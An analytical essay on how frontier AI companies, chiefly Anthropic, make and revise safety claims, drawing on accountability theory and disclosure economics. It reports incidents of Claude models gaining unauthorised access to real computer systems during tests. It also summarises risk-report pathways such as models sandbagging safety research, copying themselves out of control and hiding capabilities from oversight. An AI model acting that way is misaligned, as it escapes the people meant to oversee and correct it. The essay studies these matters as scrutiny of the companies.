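# AI companies' safety claims: self-assessment, disclosure and outside scrutiny

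## What AI companies claim about safety, and who can check it

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers and researchers call these companies frontier developers. They also make safety claims, which are public statements by a company or its leaders about how safe a system is, how the company tested it, or what the company will do about its risks.

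Most safety claims rest on self-assessment, in which the company chooses the test, holds the evidence and announces the result. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that all three firms do much of their testing in-house. This makes practical sense because developers who test during training can fix a weakness before anyone outside the company encounters it. But it still leaves the public relying on tests it did not design.

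Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a research post of 13 November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). An eval, or evaluation, is a test of a model's behaviour or abilities. Anthropic gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would score very well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person in crisis.

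### The documents

AI companies make most of their written safety claims in three kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the company's tests, results and safeguards. A risk report is published periodically and gives the company's argument about how much risk its models and practices pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in each risk report how capabilities, threats and safeguards relate to one another, and to give an overall level of risk.

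Anthropic (2026) called its framework "voluntary" when it announced the third version in February, though laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish some of this material.

Company staff generally write these documents. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches until he resigned in 2026, saying that the companies were not being nearly careful enough.

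### Who holds which information

The company has nearly everything, including its released and unreleased models, the training data, and the logs of what the models do on its own computers. Executives can ask for any of it, and they speak for the company in essays, interviews and hearings.

Outside evaluators see what the company agrees to show them. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that details about AI and its risks had come mainly from the companies until METR published an analysis of Anthropic's internal data in November 2026.

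Regulators and legislators can ask a company questions, but it may answer only some of them. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to ask about them. A follow-up letter from his office lists the questions Anthropic had not fully answered: which models and what period the 141,006 test runs in its review covered, whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds. Only Anthropic had the records needed to answer these questions.

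Journalists work from the published text and whatever a spokesperson adds. Users have the least information. They see the answers to their own questions, from which they can learn very little about what a model does in a test environment or inside the company.

### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in what evidence would disprove them and who could provide it. The four quotations below all come from Anthropic, so the differences between them are not due to differences between companies.

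*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 28 October 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Waiting to see what happens is a poor test of this claim. The report attaches no number to "very low", but suppose it means one chance in a thousand per year and a pessimist says one in twenty. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99.9% on the first estimate and 95% on the second, so observing one hardly helps to decide between them. A critic has to challenge the premises instead, for instance by showing that a model can hide behaviour which the argument assumes it cannot hide. That requires access to the model and often to the company's monitoring.

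In the post of 13 November 2026, Anthropic wrote, "We have hardened our evaluation environments." This is a claim about a process, which is much easier to refute because configuration records would show whether the company made the changes. The trouble is that Anthropic holds those records.

Outsiders could not have caught a safety lapse at Anthropic that the public knows about because the company disclosed it. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). The lapse covered about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. A setting intended for employees had switched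 off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic reached no monitoring system and staff could find it only by going back to raw transcripts. Anthropic then used one of its models to check the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 of them, and the company reported no clear malicious use.

**A claim about future conduct.** "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", Anthropic promised in the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. ASL-3 is its name for a package of safeguards that includes those classifiers, access controls and security measures. Evidence that the company had later weakened the package would show the promise broken. A conditional promise, of the form "we will pause if a model can do X", is harder to catch out, because somebody must first decide that X has happened. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research counts as met "if we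 determine" that one of two conditions holds, and the "we" is Anthropic. (METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this early-warning line, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low.)

A company can also change a promise before it comes due. Anthropic's change log lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In an earlier version, Anthropic committed to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current version drops that commitment, for a reason worth considering. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also says the goals in its safety roadmaps are "not hard commitments but rather public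 goals" and that it will grade its own progress against them.

Anthropic (2026) describes its Transparency Hub, a web page last updated on 23 July 2026, as a look at its practices for "responsible AI development". "Responsible" is a claim about character, which no single fact could refute. Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft federal bill, listed items that conflicted with the company's image, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and its abandoned commitment to slow or stop alone. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with his own list, which included the delay of a powerful model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate without settling the disagreement about character. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepts that Amodei's items cost the company a good deal, but also reports Amodei's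 remark that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the rating rose from "very low" in February to "low", and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. A misaligned model acts in ways that its makers and users would reject if they fully understood what it was doing. In the high-stakes case, such a model is relied on heavily, has access to sensitive systems, and commits sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

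The scale is Anthropic's own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) went through the document's 186 pages. He did not think there was a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", and for that reason he called the conclusion "kind of vibey". There was also a small inconsistency in Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the August report covers. The card rated alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, until Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the company deliberately chose a rating of "low".

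Anthropic also chose the evidence and the shape of the argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) the case consists of eight claims. The company first lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model that quietly holds back effort on safety research or one that copies itself out of the company's control. It then sorts misalignment into what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment confined to particular contexts. For each of the three, the risk is a product:

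risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The sum of the three products gives the risk along the eight pathways. Two further claims address what the sum omits: that the list of pathways is sufficient, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The arithmetic is sound, but the probabilities are given in words rather than numbers. Unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to stop the harm from it, so nobody can calculate the combined risk and check the result. The first of the eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the oversight that is supposed to catch them. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim fails, many of the others fail too. The evidence for it comes largely from Anthropic's own evaluations.

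Anthropic also chose the risk rating itself, and the rating did not quite follow from its argument. The company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and that it had chosen "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic rates deliberately engineered misalignment alone as a "low" risk, so the total could hardly be lower than that. He leaned towards "medium". Readers cannot tell from the document which rating is right, because neither Anthropic nor Mowshowitz measures the risk against a fixed standard.

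Outsiders could see the eight claims and many pages of supporting detail, and Mowshowitz was grateful for how much of it was new. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* noted that the public text left out some details about the cybersecurity findings behind the change. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the report for honesty. According to iXBT, Mythos 5 wrote that the report was mostly candid, but that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, which is to its credit, but the reviewer was the company's own product and one of the models under assessment.

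Human outsiders reviewed the risk report later. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, has been able to request an external review of a risk report, according to the company's policy change log, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for this one. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. It was based only on the company's internal version, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

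The change still went against Anthropic's interest. A few months before a planned stock-market listing that could be the largest ever, the company said publicly that its models had become riskier. If it had kept the rating at "very low", outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong, for the reasons above. Anthropic went further two weeks later, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the July incidents, and another reported by the UK AI Security Institute, to "a failure of operational security" and two faults in the models' alignment. A cynic could answer that candour is good for a company that sells itself on safety, and that the new rating committed Anthropic to very little. The second point has some force, because Anthropic's policy for this danger is to describe the situation in its risk reports, and no listed step depends on whether the rating is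 "very low" or "low". Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

### Two kinds of insulation

A safety claim is insulated when neither the company's own conduct nor outsiders' judgement can correct it or create consequences for making it. This can happen in two ways, either of which can occur without the other.

A company's safety assessment may cover the model but leave out the company's own conduct, such as a setting that someone left on, a test environment that nobody checked or a promise that changed. For example, Anthropic published its February risk report while the classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms, and did not consider those platforms as a source of risk. In August, by contrast, the company's own failures in testing changed the rating.

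Even when evaluators, legislators, journalists or customers find a claim weak, the company's rating, release date and sales may stay the same. Mowshowitz's judgement of "medium" had no standing in Anthropic's procedure. Casar's questions carried more weight, but several still did not get a full answer.

One company's rating of one risk cannot settle the hypothesis that safety claims are normally insulated from companies' lapses and outside criticism. The hypothesis would be weakened if companies regularly marked themselves down for their own lapses, or if outside findings delayed releases, forced corrections or cost somebody money. It would be supported if companies' safety verdicts stayed the same while the conduct they described got worse, or if critics turned out to be right and nothing changed as a result.

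## What accountability requires, and where it breaks for safety claims

Political scientists would say that a company is not accountable for an insulated safety claim. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

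Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, was writing about European public bodies. Voters delegate power to a parliament, which delegates it to ministers, who delegate it to officials in public agencies, and each can call the next to account. AI companies are different because investors, not the public, delegated power to them. Investors therefore have the clearest formal right to an explanation, but they may care about different things than the public does.

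### "This model is safe to release"

When a company makes a safety claim about a new model, the actor is the company as a whole. But so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. If the model later causes harm, they may not know whether a tester missed the problem or a manager overruled the tester. Courts often get round this by holding the whole organisation responsible.

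The claim is also odd because it is about a model, while accountability concerns an actor's conduct. A company can publish two hundred pages on how a model behaves and hardly mention who decided to release it, what they knew at the time and whether anyone objected.

Next, the explanation needs a forum. Bovens does not count information given to the general public, because no particular body has to scrutinise it. For the same reason, he thinks transparency is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Anyone can read a system card, but there is no guarantee that someone like Mowshowitz will go through it line by line.

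The company must also have a duty to explain itself. The duty can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the company has to feel bound by it. Bovens would not call it accountability if the company were free to give any account it liked. A company that can rewrite its own safety framework has nearly that much freedom. Anthropic has often rewritten its framework, though it keeps a public log of the changes. Some laws now make part of the duty compulsory.

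Accountability fails most seriously when the company has to explain its conduct. The forum needs data about what the company did and what resulted, but the company holds that data. Suppose the company runs 40 tests, the model passes 37, and the company reports only 30 of the passes. Everything it publishes is true, but a reader sees a perfect score. Without the other ten results, the reader can't tell this report from an honest account of 30 tests.

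The forum could repair the damage by asking questions if it could insist on answers. Even Casar, a member of Congress, did not get full answers from Anthropic, and he could ask only about incidents that the company had already disclosed. In January 2026 nobody outside Anthropic knew that the biological-weapons classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, so no outsider could have asked why.

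A forum that gets answers also needs a standard for judging them. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed legal standards. "Safe to release" usually means safe by the company's own threshold, and readers may not know where that threshold lies, as with Anthropic's "low" and "very low". An outside evaluator can apply a different standard, but the company can reply that it never promised to meet that standard.

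Finally, somebody must be able to act on the judgement, though not necessarily the forum itself. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their own findings. They report to a parliament, which can put pressure on a minister, who can put pressure on the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. METR is a bit like an ombudsman, since it examines a company and publishes its conclusions, but a body that could use those conclusions to put pressure on the company, as a parliament would, is missing or at least hard to identify.

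Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor answers for what it has already done. That may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because a court can order the company to compensate the customer. It is much less useful if a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. For dangers like that, the prospect of answering for its decision later has to make the company take care now. Bovens thinks many actors do adjust their behaviour in this way, but the company has to believe that outsiders would find out. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of having to pay a $1 billion fine, the expected cost is only $10 million.

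If this account is right, companies should correct their safety claims more often where an outside body can demand records and impose a cost than where they report voluntarily. If they correct themselves just as often without such a body, then the formal machinery adds little. (The comparison is harder than it sounds, because a body with access to the records will also find more to correct.)

### Sanctions and good character

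In *'Accountability'* (2000), Richard Mulgan takes the word's core sense to be an outsider calling someone to account for their actions. He says people have extended it to cover how officials behave when nobody is asking, institutions that control officials by other means, whatever makes officials responsive to the public, and dialogue between citizens. He finds each extension understandable, but thinks each could weaken the importance of external scrutiny.

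Equivalents are easy to find at AI companies. Researchers may hold themselves to high standards, or an export rule may limit what the company can sell. The company may change a chatbot after users complain, or hold a public consultation on how its models should behave. These may all be good, but none of them involves an outsider making the company explain a particular decision.

Mulgan also regards the possibility of sanctions as part of accountability. Bovens agrees, because without it an actor only provides information and commits itself to nothing. But Bovens prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman who cannot punish can still obtain redress, and forums sometimes reward good conduct.

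The choice of word matters for AI companies because, if only formal penalties count, a chief executive who gets a week of bad television coverage has faced no consequences. Bovens would count the coverage as a consequence. His example is Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose public image and career collapsed amid the publicity. Cresson also ended up before two courts, so her case doesn't cleanly show the effect of publicity alone.

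*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates the mechanism described so far from accountability as a virtue. In the virtue sense, an accountable organisation is open, fair and responsive. The disagreement over which to rely on is old. Around 1940, the political scientist Carl Friedrich argued that officials' own sense of responsibility and professional standards could keep them in line. Herman Finer replied that responsibility needed "an arrangement of correction and punishment", up to and including dismissal. Anthropic uses "responsible" in Friedrich's sense when it describes its work as "responsible AI development".

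An AI company could score very well on accountability as a virtue and still fail the other two tests. Bovens describes one of the more successful attempts to measure this virtue, the Global Accountability Framework, which the charity One World Trust developed for large international organisations. Its four parts are transparency, participation, evaluation and complaint handling. An AI company would score well on all four if it published long system cards, invited comments on its safety framework, reported every year on whether it met its own goals, and answered every complaint. It could do all this without letting any outsider open its logs, overturn its self-assessment or delay a release. Nobody would then have called the company to account in Mulgan's sense, and it would lack the kind of forum Bovens requires.

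The framework's test of transparency is whether an organisation answers all requests for information within a set time, gives reasons for refusing and has an appeals process. A strict marker might take some points off Anthropic's reply to Casar on this test. But Bovens's description of the test does not mention who hears the appeal, so a company could presumably hear it itself.

Bovens would not excuse this company so easily, since he sees the two concepts as complementary and writes that "there is no virtue without mechanisms". One of his reasons is that organisations learn what good conduct is from the forums that judge them. If so, a company that only assesses itself may slowly change its standards, even if everyone there is sincere.

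Someone who trusts a company because of its character should expect it to behave equally well where nobody can check. One could test this by comparing its safeguards on public products, which thousands of outsiders probe, with its safeguards on internal systems. Anthropic's contractor platforms are some evidence against this view, because the classifiers were missing where outsiders could not look, although Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself.

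### How policy and practice drift apart

Sincere people can run an organisation whose policies have little to do with its daily work. According to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), this happens because an organisation depends for money and support on outsiders who expect a serious organisation to have certain things, such as a safety department or an economic forecast. The organisation therefore adopts them, whether or not they improve the work. One of the paper's examples is a No Smoking sign, which protects a building's owners from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

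General rules that look good to outsiders often fit particular jobs badly. If managers checked closely, they would create a written record of their organisation breaking its own rules, so they inspect lightly, keep the goals vague and leave the details to professionals. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. This lets the organisation keep its formal policy while people do whatever the situation seems to need.

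Decoupling is not the same as fraud. Meyer and Rowan think people in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, and that relying on their good faith may be the most reasonable way to get their best efforts. They take no position on whether these organisations do better or worse overall.

Some products leave less room for decoupling than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car, and a court can find it defective. It is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate, so schools depend more on trust. An AI model resembles both. A programmer can check in an afternoon whether it writes working code, but not whether it would behave differently if it detected a test, or whether the company investigated that properly. I therefore expect decoupling to be a bigger problem for safety than for performance.

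The missing classifiers at Anthropic look like decoupling, because company policy promised a safeguard that one part of the business did not have. They may also have been a simple mistake. In Meyer and Rowan's account, the gap between policy and practice lasts because people inside the organization have reasons not to look at it closely, whereas Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and published what it found.

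If decoupling is common among AI companies, their safety frameworks should grow more alike while their practices continue to differ, and they should resist inspection of their work more than requests for documents. A researcher could refute the prediction about practices by showing that companies with stricter written frameworks also test more thoroughly and delay more releases. METR's review of Anthropic's internal risk report is already some evidence against the prediction about inspection.

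### When checking becomes a ritual

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, gives reasons to doubt that sending in auditors is enough to remedy decoupling. He traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that these demands fit poorly with what audits can do. Audits also change the organisations that undergo them. According to a summary of his research by LSE, where he is a professor of accounting, organisations were adopting numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable".

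This could happen with AI. An auditor would struggle to establish whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, but can easily check whether staff ran the tests listed in the safety framework and whether a committee signed the form. Audits would then drift towards checking paperwork, and companies would put their effort into the paperwork. The public would hear that somebody had audited the model and assume that the auditor had established whether it was hiding dangerous abilities.

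Bovens describes a similar "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at meeting the forum's requirements without necessarily getting better at their jobs. Anthropic's example of the model that refuses every question about suicide shows how easily this can happen.

Power still supported auditing. On the day his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, he wrote in The Independent that audits, often very demanding ones, are necessary, and that business and the public sector tend strongly towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected to a narrow idea of auditing that had displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones. Critics of his wider diagnosis include Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as an audit society*.

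One could test whether audits of AI companies are rituals by comparing the auditors' verdicts with what happens afterward. If companies with clean audits go on to have as many serious incidents as companies with critical ones, the public learns nothing about safety from the verdicts. But if auditors' findings regularly lead companies to repair a safeguard or change a risk rating, the audits are more than rituals, even if they generate a lot of paperwork.

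### Is reputation enough?

Perhaps accountability doesn't require this much formal procedure. An AI company that sells to banks and hospitals needs their trust. Its researchers can leave for a competitor, and they can speak up on the way out, as David Robinson did when he left OpenAI. Investors can decline to put in more money. All of these people can act without holding a hearing, and losing them could hurt a company more than a fine would.

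There is some evidence that publishing reports puts pressure on institutions even when few readers act on them. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents complained or moved their children as a result, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Published safety reports may also discipline AI companies, but the companies write those reports themselves, whereas inspectors wrote the school reports. Head teachers would have had much less to fear from publication if they had set their own tests and written up the results.

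Bovens leaves it as an empirical question whether customers, interest groups and the wider public amount to a full accountability mechanism, since they often lack the means to judge and to sanction. He also notes that different forums apply different standards. A hospital may care whether a model makes medical errors, and an investor whether it will attract lawsuits. Both could be satisfied with a model that would also help a stranger attack a power station, and any forum can react only to what it learns.

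This last point creates a problem for honest companies. Suppose two companies each have twenty serious incidents in a year. One searches its logs carefully and finds ten, the other barely looks and finds one, and both publish everything they found. A customer who counts incidents would think the careful company is ten times as dangerous. A law that requires companies to disclose the incidents they know about would not help and could make matters worse, because the easiest way to comply is to know about fewer of them.

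Bovens writes that giving an account must feel relatively safe to everyone involved if it is to help an organisation learn. Otherwise, defensive routines take over. Political forums are especially prone to scapegoating and blame games. A company might therefore be more candid in private, with people it trusts.

Privacy has drawbacks too. Bovens reports Thomas Schillemans's study of the oversight boards of independent public agencies. The boards saw major policy documents early enough to influence decisions, and the agencies took the boards' difficult questions seriously. But board members often "went native" and provided few checks. The same could happen to embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

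Another option is to show the forum how thoroughly the company searched for incidents. If customers knew that one company had searched all of its logs and the other only a small fraction, they would not hold the ten incidents against the first. That would protect candour without keeping the incidents secret, but an outsider would have to see the search records, which again raises the question of who holds the evidence.

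Anthropic's disclosures of July and August 2026, from the three intrusions to the higher risk rating, can be used to test the argument that reputation holds companies to account. If it does, customers, job applicants or investors should have reacted measurably, and should react more strongly to worse news. Meyer and Rowan would also expect the disclosures to harm Anthropic, because they think an organisation damages its legitimacy when it admits that its formal structure does not match its work. Rising sales alone would not refute either view, since a company in a growing market can gain customers while its reputation suffers. It would be more useful to compare Anthropic with competitors that had similar lapses and disclosed less, but identifying those competitors requires the information they withheld.

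## The incentives of companies and executives who make safety claims

A competitor that had the same lapses as Anthropic and kept quiet about them may simply have made the more profitable choice. Since the 1970s, economists have studied markets in which one side knows how good a product is and the other has to guess. Their models show when a statement should change anyone's mind, and they apply even when the speaker has no bad intentions.

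### Words that cost nothing

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot verify. In their 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information it can convey. In their model, a speaker who knows the facts sends a message to a listener, who then acts. The message can be informative if the two want roughly the same action, but it conveys less as their interests diverge.

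Suppose a model's true safety lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The public wants to trust the model exactly as much as it deserves, and the company wants 10 points more trust than that. Precise scores would fail because the company would add 10 to each one, the public would learn to subtract 10, and the company would then add 20. But the company can still communicate truthfully with two broad labels, "risky" for levels below 30 and "safe" for levels above. The public takes "risky" to mean about 15 and "safe" to mean about 65, the middle of each range. At exactly 30, the company wants a trust level of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it doesn't care which label it uses. At any other level, it prefers the label that brings trust closer to what it wants, which is "risky" below 30 and "safe" above.

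If the company wants 10 extra points of trust, it can credibly use at most two different words to describe its safety. If it wants 25 or more, it can't credibly use even two, and the public should ignore whatever it says.

One reason a company might want only a little extra trust is that customers who trust a model far too much will eventually have an accident and blame the company. But a company that wants as much trust as it can get, perhaps because it is about to sell shares, cannot convey anything by talk alone. The result also allows a more charitable reading of ratings such as "very low" and "low", since coarse ratings may be all that a company with mixed motives can credibly offer.

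### Why silence should give a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that when companies can prove what they claim, nearly all of them will disclose their quality, even if no law requires it.

Suppose three AI companies sell models that carry low, medium and high risk. Customers would pay 90 for the first, 60 for the second and 30 for the third if they knew which was which. If all three companies stay silent, customers pay the average, 60. The low-risk company therefore proves that its risk is low and gets 90. Customers now know that the two silent companies' models are worth 45 on average, so the medium-risk company proves that its risk is only medium and gets 60. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, customers learn that the last silent company is the high-risk one.

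If customers cannot verify the claims, the high-risk company copies the low-risk company's press release, and customers go back to paying every company 60. The low-risk company loses 30 as a result, so it has a good commercial reason to want a credible auditor.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Ronald Dye, 1985) describes another failure. A company may be silent only because it has no evidence to disclose. In a hypothetical group of six companies, two are low-risk and worth 90 each, two are medium-risk and worth 60 each, and two are high-risk and worth 30 each. One company in each pair has tested its model. The tested low-risk and medium-risk companies publish their results, which leaves the three untested companies and the tested high-risk company silent. The average value of these four is 52.5. The tested high-risk company would be valued at only 30 if it published, so it stays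 silent and outsiders can't tell it apart from the untested companies.

The more companies test, the worse this hiding place becomes. If nine in ten have tested, silence is worth only 37.5. A badly designed disclosure rule could have the opposite effect, though. Suppose the law makes companies publish every test they run but doesn't make them run any. Silence would then mean "untested", which is worth 60. A company that doesn't know its own risk can also expect 60 on average if it tests and publishes, and testing costs money, so it may decide not to find out. (This goes a step beyond Dye, who took it as given which managers had information.)

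### How much a claim should change a belief

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of models are safe, and that companies call a safe model "safe" 99% of the time and an unsafe model "safe" 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, they would call 792 of the 800 safe ones and 180 of the 200 unsafe ones "safe". A model called "safe" would therefore have a 792/972, or about 81%, chance of being safe, which is barely higher than the 80% chance before the company said anything.

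If 800 of 1,000 models were safe, an auditor who says "safe" for 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones would clear 760 safe models and 40 unsafe ones. The probability that a cleared model is safe would then be 760/800, or 95%.

| Who speaks | Belief before | After "safe" | After "not safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 80% | 81% | 29% |
| Auditor | 80% | 95% | 20% |

The last column matters because when a company almost always says "safe", the exceptions are very informative. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August should count for more than its earlier "very low", unless the company had something to gain from the admission.

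The company could reach its 90% without lying, through weak tests or testers who give their employer the benefit of the doubt. An auditor who depended on the company for work might also move towards that figure. If the auditor cleared 60% of unsafe models instead of 20%, a verdict of "safe" would raise the listener's belief that the model is safe only to 86%.

A company that knows a claim is false faces a different calculation. The claim pays when

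gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of its shares in November 2026, counting all potential shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose, again for illustration, that a false safety claim added 1%, or $15 billion, to the value of a company that size, and that exposure would remove 10%, or $150 billion. The company would gain on average if the chance of exposure were below 10%. For a fault that shows up only in internal logs, the chance may be well below that.

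A company is deterred by its own potential losses rather than the public's, and it can lose at most everything it owns. Beyond that point, a worse disaster is no more of a deterrent. Insurance may not fully cover the difference. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the insurance industry as a whole may not have "sufficient capacity" for a catastrophic AI incident. Fines would increase the company's losses, and auditors would make false safety claims more likely to be exposed.

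Probably few people at AI companies ever do this calculation, but the incentives can shape their claims anyway. A company whose reassuring claims win customers will grow whether or not the claims are true, and experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that sincere people often come to believe what suits them.

### What executives and employees have at stake

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because companies that sell shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing their owners, finances and risks. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, each of the seven founders was worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. Dario Amodei holds 237.3 million shares, so a $1 rise in the share price makes him $237 million richer. International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net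 Worth* reports that he lost $2.17 billion in one day when the shares fell 9.1%.

Each founder also sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for roughly $280 million before tax, which was 1.4% of Amodei's holding. The Tech Portal reports that a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, covers the founders' remaining shares for up to 365 days. The lock-up helps somewhat, because a founder who misled investors today would need the deception to stay hidden for a year. But a problem can last almost that long, as when the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for about eleven months.

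Other employees have a large financial stake too. CBS News cites a CNBC report that the typical Anthropic worker could be worth more than $40 million after the sale. The people who test models and write system cards are presumably among them. If one of them finds a serious fault just before a launch, reporting it may be right but may also cost their colleagues a lot of money.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which would leave Amodei with nearly $4 billion at the offer price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders vote. Even a founder who plans to give $16 billion to good causes has a strong incentive to want a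 high share price, because it determines how much the donated shares are worth.

Anthropic itself needs a lot of money. It raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion from a group of technology companies, and The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing power, at about $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford a delay. But a long delay would hurt, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains.

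Competition makes delay even more expensive. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If Anthropic holds a model back for safety testing, customers can go to OpenAI or Google in the meantime.

Some of the investors to whom Anthropic must explain itself are also its suppliers. Alphabet, Microsoft and Broadcom took part in the private placement, and all three provide Anthropic with computing infrastructure (Alphabet through Google). They have reason to want to avoid a disaster, but they also earn money when Anthropic trains and runs more models.

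Anthropic has tried to limit investors' influence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the US filing that contains the prospectus, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to release a model early. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust can be overruled by the founders and employees together, the same people who have the $20 billion and the $40 million.

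### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's section has 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600. The second-longest in that comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is unlikely to pose an existential risk.

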